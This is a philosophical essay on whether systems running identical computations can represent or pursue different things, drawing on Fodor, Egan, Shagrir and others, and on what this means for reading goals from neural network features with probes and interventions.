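# Whether identical computations can carry different content, and what this means for reading goals from a model's internal features

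## Computation, content and the claim that the first ignores the second

We can describe a computing system by its steps, meaning the states it passes through and the rules that take it from each state to the next. We can also describe what those states are about, such as a bank balance, the weather or the road ahead of a car. Philosophers of mind have argued for half a century over whether the steps determine what the states are about. The question now matters to people who study artificial neural networks, because they examine a trained network's internals to find out what it represents and, in some cases, what goals it has. If two systems could run the same computation but represent or pursue different things, a complete record of the computation would not be enough to determine what a system represents or pursues.

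### What a computation is

The textbook model of computation is the Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a paper tape divided into cells, a scanner that reads one cell at a time, and a limited number of states. At each step the scanner writes a symbol, erases one, or moves one cell forward or back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that only the symbol in the current cell and the machine's current state determine which of these happens. A table gives the instruction for every combination. A neural network has no tape, but rules govern it just as strictly. Each unit has a number called its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each activation it receives from other units by a weight, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum.

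"The same computation" can mean producing the same outputs from the same inputs, or also using the same steps to do so. For example, two programs may both put names into alphabetical order, one by swapping neighbours until the list is sorted, the other by splitting the list and merging the sorted halves. Their inputs and outputs match, but their steps differ. Computational duplicates match in their steps as well, though they need not be made of the same material, since the same steps could run on silicon or, in principle, on neurons.

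### Vehicle and content

On a road map, a thin blue line stands for a river. Philosophers call the ink line the vehicle of the representation and the river its content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also uses maps to explain these terms. Someone who knows nothing about rivers can still measure or photocopy the line. If the river changes course, the map becomes wrong even though the line is the same.

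In a computer, the vehicles are voltages, symbols or patterns of activation. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, pictures an adding device as two rows. The bottom row holds physical states, and the top row holds the numbers those states stand for. Going into the state for *n* and then the state for *m* causes the device to go into the state for *n* + *m*, and all of this causation takes place in the bottom row.

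### The formality thesis

The philosopher Jerry Fodor turned that last observation into a general doctrine about minds. In *Methodological solipsism considered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology* (1980), he held that mental processes are computations and so have access only to the formal properties of representations. By formal he meant non-semantic, which excludes properties such as meaning, reference and truth. Applied to computation in general, this is the formality thesis: computational steps depend on the form of symbols and never on their content. Form is something like shape, whatever allows the machinery to treat one symbol differently from another.

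His example is a machine that answers baseball questions. Someone asks it for the most wins by a National League pitcher since Dizzy Dean, and it types out that Robin Roberts won 28. The programmer may take this as a statement about Roberts, but neither that interpretation nor the statement's truth affects the computation. Fodor pointed to Terry Winograd's program from the early 1970s, which reported on and rearranged a set of toy blocks that did not exist. Winograd had set up the computer's memory as it would have been if the blocks were real, and the program ran accordingly.

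Fodor admits in the full text, which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*, that nobody has a complete list of semantic properties, so the thesis's notion of formality has to remain "intuitive and metaphoric". He also meant the thesis to cover more than sentence-like symbols. Rotating an image, for example, counts as a formal operation even though an image has no grammar. This breadth matters for neural networks because their activations are not obviously arranged like words in a sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most researchers who model the mind with such networks still accept a general version of the thesis.

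### Three claims that pass for one

People who invoke the formality thesis often have one of two further claims in mind as well. It helps to give each a name.

1. Formality: computational steps are insensitive to content.
2. Independence: one can identify which computation a system performs without mentioning content.
3. Divergence: computational duplicates can differ in content.

Whether computation is independent of content is disputed. In *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Piccinini (2015) supports independence by pointing out that a programmer can make a computer alphabetize meaningless strings of letters. The strings stand for nothing, but the computer is clearly alphabetizing them. Piccinini defends a mechanistic view of computation, on which a system's organisation and functions settle what it computes. He agrees that most computers manipulate representations, but he treats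 this as a separate fact about them. Egan gives a related example. A mariner who knows the vectors from home port to the ship and to a buried treasure can find the course to the treasure by subtracting the first from the second. One model of how the brain guides a reaching hand uses the same subtraction, and the mathematical description fits both cases without mentioning treasure or hands.

The semantic view is opposed to independence. On this view, what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. Shagrir holds in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that laptops and nervous systems compute because they have certain semantic properties, while stomachs and hurricanes lack such properties and do not compute. An awkward consequence, which Colombo (2026) points out in *Computational Theory of Mind*, is that a brain without representations could not compute. Someone who holds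 the semantic view can still accept formality, because each step may depend on form alone while content determines which of several descriptions of those steps counts as *the* computation.

Divergence, the claim that computational duplicates can differ in content, matters most for reading goals from a network. It does not follow from formality, the claim that no step of a computation responds to content. Suppose a program derives A and also B from "A # B", and derives "A # B" from A and B. Suppose also that a mark means "and" simply because a system uses it in this way. Each step of the program still responds only to the mark's shape, so formality holds. But every computational duplicate uses the mark in the same way, so every duplicate means "and" by it. On this supposition, duplicates could not differ in content.

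Independence also does not imply divergence. We can identify a triangle by the lengths of its sides without mentioning its angles, but those lengths still determine the angles. The semantic view creates a problem for the wording of divergence. If content helps determine which computation a system performs, two systems that differ in the relevant content do not perform the same computation, even if their internal steps match in form. The puzzle remains if we reword divergence to say that systems whose internal steps match in form can differ in content.

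In 1980 Fodor himself maintained that two thoughts in one thinker differ in content only if the representations behind them differ in form. He allowed exceptions. If there were two lakes named Erie, two people could each think "Lake Erie is wet" with the same representation and be thinking about different lakes. Two people who think "I'm ill" may have everything in their heads the same, yet one may be right and the other wrong. He advised keeping two ways of sorting thoughts, one by form alone and one partly by what the thoughts refer to.

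### Narrow content, wide content and what might fix them

Philosophers have since named the two sortings narrow and wide content. A system's internal state alone fixes its narrow content, so any exact duplicate shares it. Wide content also depends on the system's surroundings or history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* illustrates the difference with a penny, whose exact copies must share its shape but need not be in someone's pocket. Externalism is the view that at least some content is wide, and its best-known argument is Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, where the word "water" refers to a different liquid. Some philosophers conclude that nearly all content is wide, others that the argument fails and all content is narrow, and others accept both kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Computational Theory of Mind*,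 Fodor accepted both kinds in 1980 but gave up narrow content in the 1990s.

If externalism is true, divergence follows, because one can hold the internal steps fixed and vary the surroundings. Whether it is true depends on what gives a vehicle its content. A bare pairing of states with things will not do, since, as Egan remarks, "mappings are cheap": with enough ingenuity one can pair the states of the adding device with almost anything. The main proposals for something stronger are these:

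- Information carried: a state represents what it reliably goes along with, as smoke goes along with fire.
- Causal or inferential role: a state represents what it does because of what leads to it and what it leads to.
- Selection history (teleosemantics): a state represents what evolution, learning or training shaped it to track or bring about.
- Structural resemblance: a set of states represents a domain because relations among the states mirror relations among the things in that domain.
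- Best interpretation: a state represents whatever it stands for in the reading that makes most sense of the whole system.

The proposals differ on whether duplicates must share content. If role includes only what happens inside the system, duplicates share all their content, as in the case of "#". If content depends on information or selection history, duplicates can differ, because the same internal state can correlate with different things in different places or have a different past. Resemblance alone doesn't settle whether they share content, since one pattern may mirror several domains. Every proposal also has to allow for error. A belief or a map can be mistaken, whereas a tree's rings correlate with its age but cannot get it wrong.

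### Why a goal is more than a content

Knowing that an internal state has the content *the door is shut* does not yet show what the system is aiming for. A person can believe that the door is shut, fear that it is, or be trying to shut it. Philosophers call believing, fearing and aiming attitudes, and a person can have any of them toward the same content. They differ in function. Someone who believes that the door is shut should drop the belief on finding it open, while someone who aims for it to be shut should keep the aim and shut it.

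In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests that a thermostat may represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim for it to be 70. Both states concern temperature, but the first is a reading and the second a target because, when they differ, the heating runs until the reading matches the setting, while the setting stays the same. Chalmers thinks this distinction matters for safety, since an AI system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Finding single concepts tells an investigator even less, since *kill* and *humans* are both active whether the system represents *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*.

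Goal attribution, the claim that a system pursues a certain outcome, therefore requires both a content and a role in guiding action. If internal organisation determines whether something plays that role, then when one duplicate has a target, the other does too, but the content of their targets could still differ.

### Features, probes and interventions

Researchers who try to explain how trained networks work usually look for features. At any moment, the activations in one layer of a network form a long list of numbers. A feature is a single entry in that list, or a fixed weighted mixture of many entries (a "direction"), that researchers treat as one meaningful item. The word causes confusion because, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, the field uses it both for the item inside the model and for what that item stands for outside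 it, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. In the terms above, the item inside is a vehicle, and a researcher's label for it is a claim about its content.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a network's activations. For example, they might run thousands of true and false sentences through a language model, train the probe to tell the two groups apart from the recorded activations, and then test it on new sentences. Success shows that the activations carry the information and, if the probe is simple, that the information is in an accessible format, but not that the network uses it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish between carrying information, having it in an accessible format, and using it. They add that correlation alone doesn't determine content. A cell in the visual cortex that fires at an edge in the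 image often also fires at the boundary of an object or at texture, so if correlation were enough for representation, the cell would represent all three.

Researchers test whether a network uses a state by intervening on its activations. They delete some, replace them with activations from another run, or push them along a chosen direction, and look at what changes downstream. The search for "beliefs" in language models started with probing alone. As Williams and colleagues recount, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes in 2023 to detect whether a statement was true and described the result as extracting the model's internal belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes generalised poorly, and objected that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and added interventions.

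Interventions are the stronger evidence, but they cannot distinguish computational duplicates, because by definition the same change inside each has the same effects. A trained probe also gives the same reading on both. Only the labels researchers used to train the probe came from outside the network, and those could differ if the duplicates were in different surroundings. So if divergence is true, duplicates can differ in content in ways that tests on their internals alone cannot detect.

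A question about content can also stay open for two different reasons. It is underdetermined if it has an answer that the evidence may never settle, such as what was written in a letter that burned before anyone read it. It is indeterminate if it has no answer, such as the blood type of a fictional character whose creator never gave them one. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, following W. V. Quine, thought the contents of minds could be indeterminate: where behaviour allows two conflicting interpretations of a thinker, there is no fact about which is correct. Whether a question stays open depends partly on what counts as evidence. Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to go on, as Chalmers observes, while David Lewis gave his interpreter all the physical facts about the person, so a question left open by Davidson's evidence may be settled by Lewis's. Duplicates whose contents diverge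 can still each have a definite content, settled by facts about their surroundings or their past.

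## One program that could be playing chess or simulating a war

Fodor pointed out in *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978) that a computer simulating a war and a computer playing chess could go through the same internal steps. This is an early example of computational duplicates that seem to differ in content. Suppose a chess program stores the board as a list of 64 numbers, one for each square, with 0 for an empty square, 2 for a white knight, and so on. A designer of war games could draw a map with 64 sectors and give each kind of military unit the moves of one chess piece. The same program could then run the war game unchanged, with the list recording which units hold which sectors and a 2 standing for, say, a helicopter squadron.

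According to Dennett's *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), Fodor was attacking artificial intelligence research, and procedural semantics in particular. Procedural semantics is the view that a sentence's meaning is the procedure a computer carries out in response to it. If a program translates an English question into machine code, for example, then on this view the resulting instructions give the question's meaning. Fodor replied that the instructions need interpreting too. They tell the machine to copy a number from one memory location to another, and it can do so whether the numbers concern chess or a war. Translation into code therefore leaves out what links a word to the things it is about. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird accused Fodor in 1978 of attacking a straw man, and Dennett agrees. But even if Fodor was unfair to his opponents, his point that the same instructions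 can serve for chess or a war still stands.

Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, describes two games that share one set of rules. In peg solitaire, a cross-shaped board has 33 holes, with a peg in every hole but the centre one. A player jumps one peg over a neighbour into an empty hole, removes the neighbour, and tries to finish with a single peg in the centre. The other game uses two baskets and 33 dominoes, each marked with a letter and a numeral. D4 begins in the finish basket and the rest begin in the start basket. The player tries to end with only D4 in the start basket. Each move switches each of three dominoes in sequence, such as D2, D3 and D4, to the opposite basket. A move is legal only when the finish basket holds exactly one of the three, and it is not the middle one.

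These unrelated-looking games match if we label each hole by row and column and treat a domino in the start basket as a peg. Switching D2, D3 and D4 is then the same move as jumping the peg in D2 over D3 into D4. Haugeland calls two such systems formally equivalent because their positions pair off one to one, their starting positions correspond, and every change of position a player can make in the first game has a corresponding change in the second, so one program could play both.

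### An adder that also multiplies

Relabelling can even change which arithmetic operation a device counts as performing. Suppose a device goes into state *m* + *n* whenever it receives states *m* and *n*, so that 3 and 4 put it into state 7. The device adds if state *n* stands for the number *n*, but it multiplies if state *n* stands for 2ⁿ, because 2ᵐ × 2ⁿ = 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ. Under the second labelling, states 3, 4 and 7 stand for 8, 16 and 128, and 8 × 16 = 128.

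Engineers used slide rules for centuries. A slide rule adds two lengths when the user slides one stick along another, but its scales place each number at a distance proportional to its logarithm, so the user reads off a product. With evenly spaced scales, the same sticks would give a sum. In *Interpretational Semantics*, Robert Cummins compares the two rows of an adding machine, physical states below and numbers above, to the spans of London's Tower Bridge. On a slide rule, we can change the upper span, the numbers, while the lower span, the positions of the sticks, stays the same.

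Relabelling the contents of any consistent reading gives another consistent reading. Let *f*(*s*, *t*) be the state the device enters on receiving states *s* and *t*. A reading *I* assigns a content to each state, and it is consistent if some operation *g* on the contents satisfies *I*(*f*(*s*, *t*)) = *g*(*I*(*s*), *I*(*t*)) for all states. Let *r* be any one-to-one relabelling of the contents, and let each state *s* stand for *r*(*I*(*s*)) instead. Define a new operation *h* by *h*(*r*(*x*), *r*(*y*)) = *r*(*g*(*x*, *y*)). Then *r*(*I*(*f*(*s*, *t*))) = *r*(*g*(*I*(*s*), *I*(*t*))) = *h*(*r*(*I*(*s*)), *r*(*I*(*t*))), so the new reading is consistent too.

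How natural *h* is depends on *r*. If *r* doubles every number, *h* is still addition, and the device that went from 3 and 4 to 7 has added 6 and 8 to get 14. If *r* takes *n* to 2ⁿ, *h* is multiplication. If *r* swaps 7 and 100 and leaves every other number alone, the device's answer for 3 and 4 is 100, and *h* is a peculiar operation that matches addition unless 7 or 100 is one of the inputs or their ordinary sum.

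Hilary Putnam applied the same construction to whole languages in 1981. In a world containing only Ann, who is tall, and Bob, who is not, "Ann is tall" is true. It stays true if each name refers to the other person and "tall" applies to anyone whose counterpart in the swap is tall, because "Ann" then refers to Bob, whose counterpart is Ann, and she is tall. Every other true sentence about Ann and Bob also stays true if its predicates are reinterpreted in the same way. Putnam concluded that which sentences are true does not determine what their words refer to.

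### Dropping content or keeping it

If a computer runs the same way whatever its symbols stand for, perhaps psychologists who think of the mind as a computer should stop talking about the content of thoughts. Stephen Stich argued for this in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). On his syntactic theory of mind, psychologists should describe mental states only by their form and by their causal relations to stimuli, behaviour and one another.

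Stich argued, in part, that we attribute beliefs to other people by comparing them with ourselves, which gives no firm answer when they are very unlike us. His example is Mrs T, an old woman whose memory has failed. When asked about President McKinley, she replies that he "was assassinated", but she cannot say whether he is dead, so it is unclear whether she believes that he was assassinated. Stich thought that a science of the mind could skip this question and describe which sentence-like states she still has and how they interact. He also held that psychological explanations should use only properties that depend on a person's current internal physical state. By that standard, the chess machine and the war machine are in the same states.

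In *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, Schweizer reaches a similar conclusion from relabelling alone. Any formal system has arbitrarily many interpretations, and the intended one makes no difference to how the system runs. Schweizer infers that content plays no role in a computational mind and is at most a convenient interpretation that theorists add from outside.

Fodor accepted the premise about computation but wanted to keep content, because explanations of behaviour depend on how people represent things. Oedipus courted Jocasta because he thought of her as Jocasta. He would have acted differently if he had thought of her as his mother, although Jocasta and his mother were the same woman. Fodor's 1980 paper already tied such differences in content to differences in form, which can affect behaviour. Psychologists could then state their generalisations in terms of content while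 the machinery responded to form. Fodor took formality to describe how mental processes work, whereas Stich took it to limit what psychology may talk about.

Figdor's *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought* (2008) examines three claims that the philosopher Ned Block used to sum up the tension: a thought's content affects behaviour; that content consists of the meanings of internal representations; and the brain's processors respond to the form of those representations, not their meanings. Each claim looks true, but together they seem incompatible. Stich gives up the first. Figdor questions an assumption behind the third, that the identity of the neural structures processors respond to doesn't depend on the person's surroundings. If surroundings help determine which neural structure something is, content might affect behaviour after all. This may be true of brains, but it's harder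 to apply to the chess machine, whose engineers built it so that each step depends on voltages.

Fodor later loosened the link between content and form. According to Brook and Stainton's *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (1997), by 1994 he held that content consists of causal or lawlike relations between internal states and the world, so no internal state can guarantee a particular content. He settled for a reliable connection, like the one between looking like a dollar bill and being one, which the police maintain by stopping counterfeiters. Brook and Stainton object that Fodor never identifies anything that keeps form and content connected in this way. His answer to Twin Earth cases, for example, is only that they do not arise in our world or in worlds with similar laws. That answer would not work for the chess and war machines, since people can easily run one program for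 two purposes.

### Whether a rich program has only one sensible reading

An adder is so simple that its several readings may not be surprising. A chess program has far more structure, and perhaps each additional rule eliminates some readings until one is left, as each additional letter does in a cryptogram. Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s how to estimate the number of letters needed, as Wolfram Science's *Basic theory of cryptography* recounts. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, or about 2⁸⁸. English is so predictable that each additional letter of the message eliminates about eight in nine of the remaining wrong keys (2³·² is roughly 9). Dividing 88 by 3.2 gives about 28, so a message of around 28 letters should have only one sensible solution.

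Haugeland tries reinterpreting the output of an imaginary machine that prints strings of arithmetical symbols, such as "+ 1 − 5 9 4 0" and "8 4 − 1 × 5 =". The strings are gibberish when read in the usual way. The machine uses fifteen symbols, and there are over a trillion ways to shuffle their usual meanings. Most of these produce more nonsense or wildly false equations, but Haugeland gives one that makes all the sample strings true. Under it, the first string reads 5 = 4 + 7 − 6, and the second reads 8 − 4 = 3 + 1. It also allows predictions. If the machine has printed "7 4 0 1", which now means "9 − 6 =", the next symbol should be the one for 3. Haugeland counts this as the better interpretation because a system whose outputs are constantly and randomly false makes no sense.

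Those trillion readings only shuffle the usual meanings, but the recipe for the adder allows others. For example, each numeral could stand for 2 raised to the power of its value in Haugeland's successful reading. The plus sign would then mean "times", the minus sign would mean "divided by", and the remaining operations would change to match. The first string would read 32 = 16 × 128 ÷ 64, which is also true. A longer program would not rule out such readings, because the recipe works for any number of states. It would also work for a network trained on the moves of a board game. Codebreakers get a unique answer because they assume that the message is in English and that the key is of a certain kind. If the words of the decoded message could also change their meanings together, no message would be long enough to give a unique answer.

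So richness can narrow down a list of candidate readings, but something else has to limit what goes on the list. David Lewis, replying to Putnam, proposed that some properties are more natural than others and so are better candidates for what words mean. This rules out the operation that differs from addition only around 7 and 100, but it doesn't decide between addition and multiplication, which are equally natural. It is also unlikely to decide between a chess piece and a helicopter squadron.

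Connections to the world are a better way to rule out interpretations. In Haugeland's example, a system with sensors produces a certain symbol whenever a rabbit runs past. Reading that symbol as a report of a flaming giraffe would make poor sense of the system. Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, accepts that the states of a visual system might happen to vary with the stock market or with plausible moves in a game of chess. She sets such readings aside because the system has no causal connection to the market or to an opponent's moves, and because the theorist set out to explain sight. Likewise, if a camera and a mechanical arm connect the chess program to a wooden board, the war reading becomes less plausible because no regiments affect the program's inputs.

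Putnam answered that one can reinterpret the word "cause" along with all the others. The usual rejoinder is that causation itself is supposed to limit the readings, whatever anyone means by the word. That seems to me the right reading of the causal theory, but anyone who accepts it concedes that the limit comes from outside the program. Two machines running the same program could be connected to different things.

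### Symbols that have their meanings essentially

The chess and war example assumes that a symbol stays the same symbol when we remove its meaning. Michael Rescorla questions this in *From Ockham to Turing*, where he explores the view that many core mental computations consist of "inherently representational elements". On this view, a mental symbol for five, unlike the ink mark "5", could not have stood for something else, because anything that did not stand for five would be a different symbol.

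In the 3:16 AM interview *Bayesian Models*, Rescorla calls the standard view that computation is sensitive to syntax but not semantics an "ungrounded philosophical dogma". His evidence comes partly from Bayesian models, which describe the mind as weighing uncertain evidence about the world. These models posit mental states with content, so their success gives us reason to believe that such states exist. Tyler Burge similarly thinks that explanations in the psychology of perception classify states by what they represent.

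Rescorla (2016), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, holds that a physical system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it. Some models mention content, so their accuracy can depend on more than the system's internal steps. Suppose a machine receives "115" and "20" and prints "5". Among people who write numbers in base ten, it has found the greatest common divisor of 115 and 20. Among people who write in base thirteen, the same marks stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1, so the machine has made a mistake. A model that describes the machine as finding greatest common divisors is accurate in the first community and inaccurate in the second, although the machinery is the same. By this reasoning, the chess run and the war run would be different computations.

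The two runs still share the same steps, even if we call them different computations. As Egan notes in *How to Think about Mental Content*, a property is essential only relative to a way of classifying things. A coin is essentially money if we sort objects by legal status, but not if we sort them by metal and shape. Likewise, the two runs are different computations if we sort them by content, but the same computation if we sort them by form. Someone who sorts by content still has to explain why a given state represents a knight rather than a helicopter squadron.

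Christopher Peacocke brought content into computation for a different reason. In a 1994 paper that Egan quotes, he argued that psychologists often want to explain how a person comes to be in a state with a certain content. An explanation that mentions only non-semantic states seems to explain only the non-semantic side of the result. Peacocke therefore proposed "content-involving" computation, in which the content of one state is computed from the contents of earlier ones. On his view, too, the chess run and the war run would be different computations.

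Egan replies that Peacocke has not spelled out what a content-involving algorithm is, and that we can explain the content without one. The formal theory explains how a device gets from one state to the next, and an interpretation explains why doing this in a particular setting amounts to exercising some ability. In the chess case, the program's search procedure would explain why it changed one number in its list, and the interpretation why that change counts as an attack on the queen.

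I think this answers Peacocke's complaint, but the adder raises a problem for another part of Egan's view. She says a device computes the same mathematical function in any environment, and grants in a footnote that naming a mathematical function already interprets the device's states in a way. The adder's steps alone do not determine whether it is adding or multiplying, so the computation itself may not be fixed.

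### From several readings to different contents

The example assumes formality, one of the three claims in the first section, because Fodor starts with machines whose steps respond only to form. That assumption is uncontroversial for ordinary computers, which engineers build to work that way, but showing that minds work the same way would take a separate argument. The example lends some support to independence, since we can describe the list of 64 numbers and the rules for changing it without mentioning knights or helicopters. But Rescorla and Peacocke can accept that description and still deny that it captures the computation a psychologist cares about.

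Two machines running the same program differ in content only if some fact connects one to chess and the other to war. It is not enough that the program can be read both ways, since a cloud can look like a camel from one side and a whale from the other without representing either. With ordinary software, the users may supply the connection. If one machine sits in a chess club and the other in a military college, people treat the first machine's outputs as chess moves and the second's as military manoeuvres. But Fodor said that a programmer's interpretation does not make the baseball machine refer to Robin Roberts. By that standard, neither machine has content of its own, so their contents do not diverge. They do diverge if the kind of causal connections Fodor invoked for people also give machines content, and if the two machines have different connections.

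Without such additions, the example supports only the conclusion that the steps do not determine a single reading among the consistent ones. A philosopher who thinks content is just internal structure can accept this and say that both machines have the same content, limited to what the chess and war readings have in common.

The machine's goal is also uncertain. A chess program typically searches for sequences of moves that trap the opposing king. On the war reading, the same search looks for ways to trap an enemy commander, so the target has the same role but different content. If the machine is only simulating the war, it may have no such target. The search could represent a general's planning, as a novelist can describe a character's ambition without sharing it. What people have connected to the machine's output determines whether the search result moves a piece, sends an order to troops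 or becomes a line in a report that nobody acts on.

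## One circuit that can be read as AND or as OR

The program's numbers stand for different things in the chess and war readings, but both readings have the same numbers in the list at each step. With a logic gate, one of the small circuits that digital computers are built from, even the numbers can depend on the reading. Suppose a gate has two input wires and one output wire, each carrying either a low voltage (under 5 volts) or a high one (5 volts or more). The output is high when at least one input is high. Engineers choose which voltage stands for 1, or true, and which stands for 0, or false.

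| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| high | low | high | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

With the same voltages, the gate computes OR if high voltage is read as 1 and AND if low voltage is read as 1. Under the first reading, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, and under the second, it is 1 only when both inputs are.

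AND and OR are duals, which means that swapping 0 and 1 in the inputs and the output turns either function into the other. In symbols, *A* AND *B* equals NOT (NOT *A* OR NOT *B*). Fresco (2021), in *Long-arm functional individuation of computation*, mentions two more dual pairs: NAND and NOR, which reverse the outputs of AND and OR, and XOR and XNOR, which test whether two inputs differ or match. Some gates are unchanged by the swap, such as the majority gate, which outputs whatever value most of its three inputs have.

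The swap is a small version of the relabelling that turned the adder into a multiplier. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, call both cases interpretative indeterminacy, because the only open question is what the system's states stand for. This is one kind of computational indeterminacy, which Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, define as a fixed physical system potentially computing several functions, with no fact of the matter about which one it is actually computing. Several philosophers in this debate think that facts outside the gate do settle the matter, and that the gate's physics alone only underdetermines the answer.

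A sceptic can dismiss the swapped labels, because the gate doesn't change when an engineer writes 1 for low voltage.

### A gate with three voltage ranges

Shagrir describes a gate for which this reply does not work. Its wires carry low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6) or high (7 to 10) voltages. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium in every other case. To use it as an ordinary two-valued gate, someone has to decide whether medium counts as 0, like low, or as 1, like high.

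| Inputs, in either order | Output | If medium counts as 0 | If medium counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes AND if medium counts as 0 and OR if medium counts as 1. Low is 0 and high is 1 in both readings, so the difference doesn't come from swapping the labels.

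This case is harder to dismiss because the two readings disagree about which states are the same. On the gate with two ranges, a low input and a high input are different whichever one we call 1. On the gate with three ranges, a low input and a medium input both count as 0 on the AND reading, but on the OR reading the low input is 0 and the medium input is 1. Renaming 0 and 1 can't remove that disagreement because it doesn't change which inputs count as the same. Papayannopoulos and colleagues call this functional indeterminacy. It arises when someone sorts physical states into types, before the types stand for anything.

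Only two of the three ways to sort the three voltage ranges into two types give a consistent table. Grouping low with high fails because two high inputs give a high output, while a high and a low input give a medium one, so inputs of the same types would lead to outputs of different types. Hilary Putnam and John Searle made the much more sweeping claim that almost any physical system implements any program, and critics replied that the two had grouped together physical states with nothing in common. Shagrir's types, by contrast, are ranges of neighbouring voltages, much like the ones engineers use.

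He also describes a companion gate whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. It computes XOR if medium counts as 0 and OR if medium counts as 1. If both gates receive the same two inputs and medium counts as 0, together they add two binary digits. For inputs 1 and 1, the AND gate outputs 1 and the XOR gate outputs 0, giving "10", which is two in binary. If medium counts as 1, both gates compute OR, so their combined output is always "00" or "11". Larger circuits built from such gates can likewise fit two descriptions with the same number of gates.

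### From two readings to the semantic view

Shagrir uses these gates to argue for the semantic view of computation. He distinguishes implementing a function from computing it. The gate with three ranges implements both AND and OR, because both descriptions fit its causal structure, regardless of what its states mean. But he thinks we usually say a system computes only one of the functions it implements, the one that explains how it does its task.

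Suppose one person adds binary digits with the pair of gates just described, and another adds them with a pair of ordinary gates that have only two ranges. Their devices seem to compute the same thing, and learning that the first could also serve as two ORs would not change anybody's mind about that. But if the first person later uses the same device for a task that relies on the OR reading, the two devices no longer compute the same thing, although neither has changed inside. The internal physics supports both functions, so something else must determine which one the device computes.

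Shagrir argues that content determines whether the gate's computation is AND or OR. In a sensor that sorts fruit, for example, if low and medium voltages both stand for apples and high stands for oranges, the gate computes AND. If low stands for apples and medium and high both stand for oranges, it computes OR. The computation depends only on which voltages share a content, so it would be the same if the same groups stood for green and red. By this test, the chess program and the war program perform the same computation, because replacing knights with helicopter squadrons does not change which states differ in content. Shagrir places his view between Tyler Burge's, that any difference in content can change the computation, and Egan's, that none does.

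Several of Shagrir's critics accept that one gate can implement two functions, and some accept that facts outside the gate determine which one it computes. But they deny that those facts have to be about content. Shagrir admits that his argument does not deal directly with systems that have no content. For those systems, he relies on his separate view that nothing without content computes, which he also applies to old-fashioned vending machines.

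### Egan and the robot arm

Shagrir pressed this point in response to Egan's book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). The book presents her Jean Nicod lectures, which *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi, 2026) describes as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism about representation in psychology. Egan writes in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that treating a brain state as a representation does not require any special relation between the state and what it is about, and that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. She calls such content a gloss on the scientific theory, but she treats the underlying computation as real and describes it by its mathematical function.

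If content helps determine which function a circuit computes, the computation is partly a gloss too. Shagrir makes this objection in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, using a simple gate whose output is high when at least one input is high. The gate controls a robot arm with touch sensors on the left and right of its gripping surface. In one set-up, pressure on a sensor produces a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, so the arm moves when there is pressure on either side. In the other, pressure produces a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, so the arm moves only when there is pressure on both sides. Shagrir says that OR explains the arm's behaviour in the first set-up and AND explains it in the second, although the gate is the same. He attributes the difference to what the voltages represent.

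Those are two of the four ways to connect the arm. If pressure sends a high voltage and a low output moves the arm, the arm moves only when there is no pressure on either side, which is NOR. If pressure sends a low voltage and a high output moves the arm, the arm moves unless there is pressure on both sides, which is NAND.

Egan replies in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that ordinary causal facts explain all of this. How the gate responds to given voltages is an internal causal fact. The relevant external facts are also causal, and none of them concerns what represents what. We can also describe the voltages as representing pressure, but this does not explain why the arm moves. She writes that once we have specified what the gate does at each voltage, "there is nothing indeterminate about S's computational description", where S is the gate.

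Egan is right about the arm, because an engineer could follow the voltages from sensor to gate to motor and predict every movement without supposing that any voltage represents anything. Shagrir's appeal to content also needs a further assumption. In the second set-up, the arm moves when there is pressure on both sides, but we can equally say that it stays still when there is no pressure on the left or none on the right. The contents are the same in both descriptions, but the first describes AND and the second describes OR. To get AND, we have to pair 1 with the presence of pressure. That choice is natural, but it doesn't follow from the fact that low voltages represent pressure.

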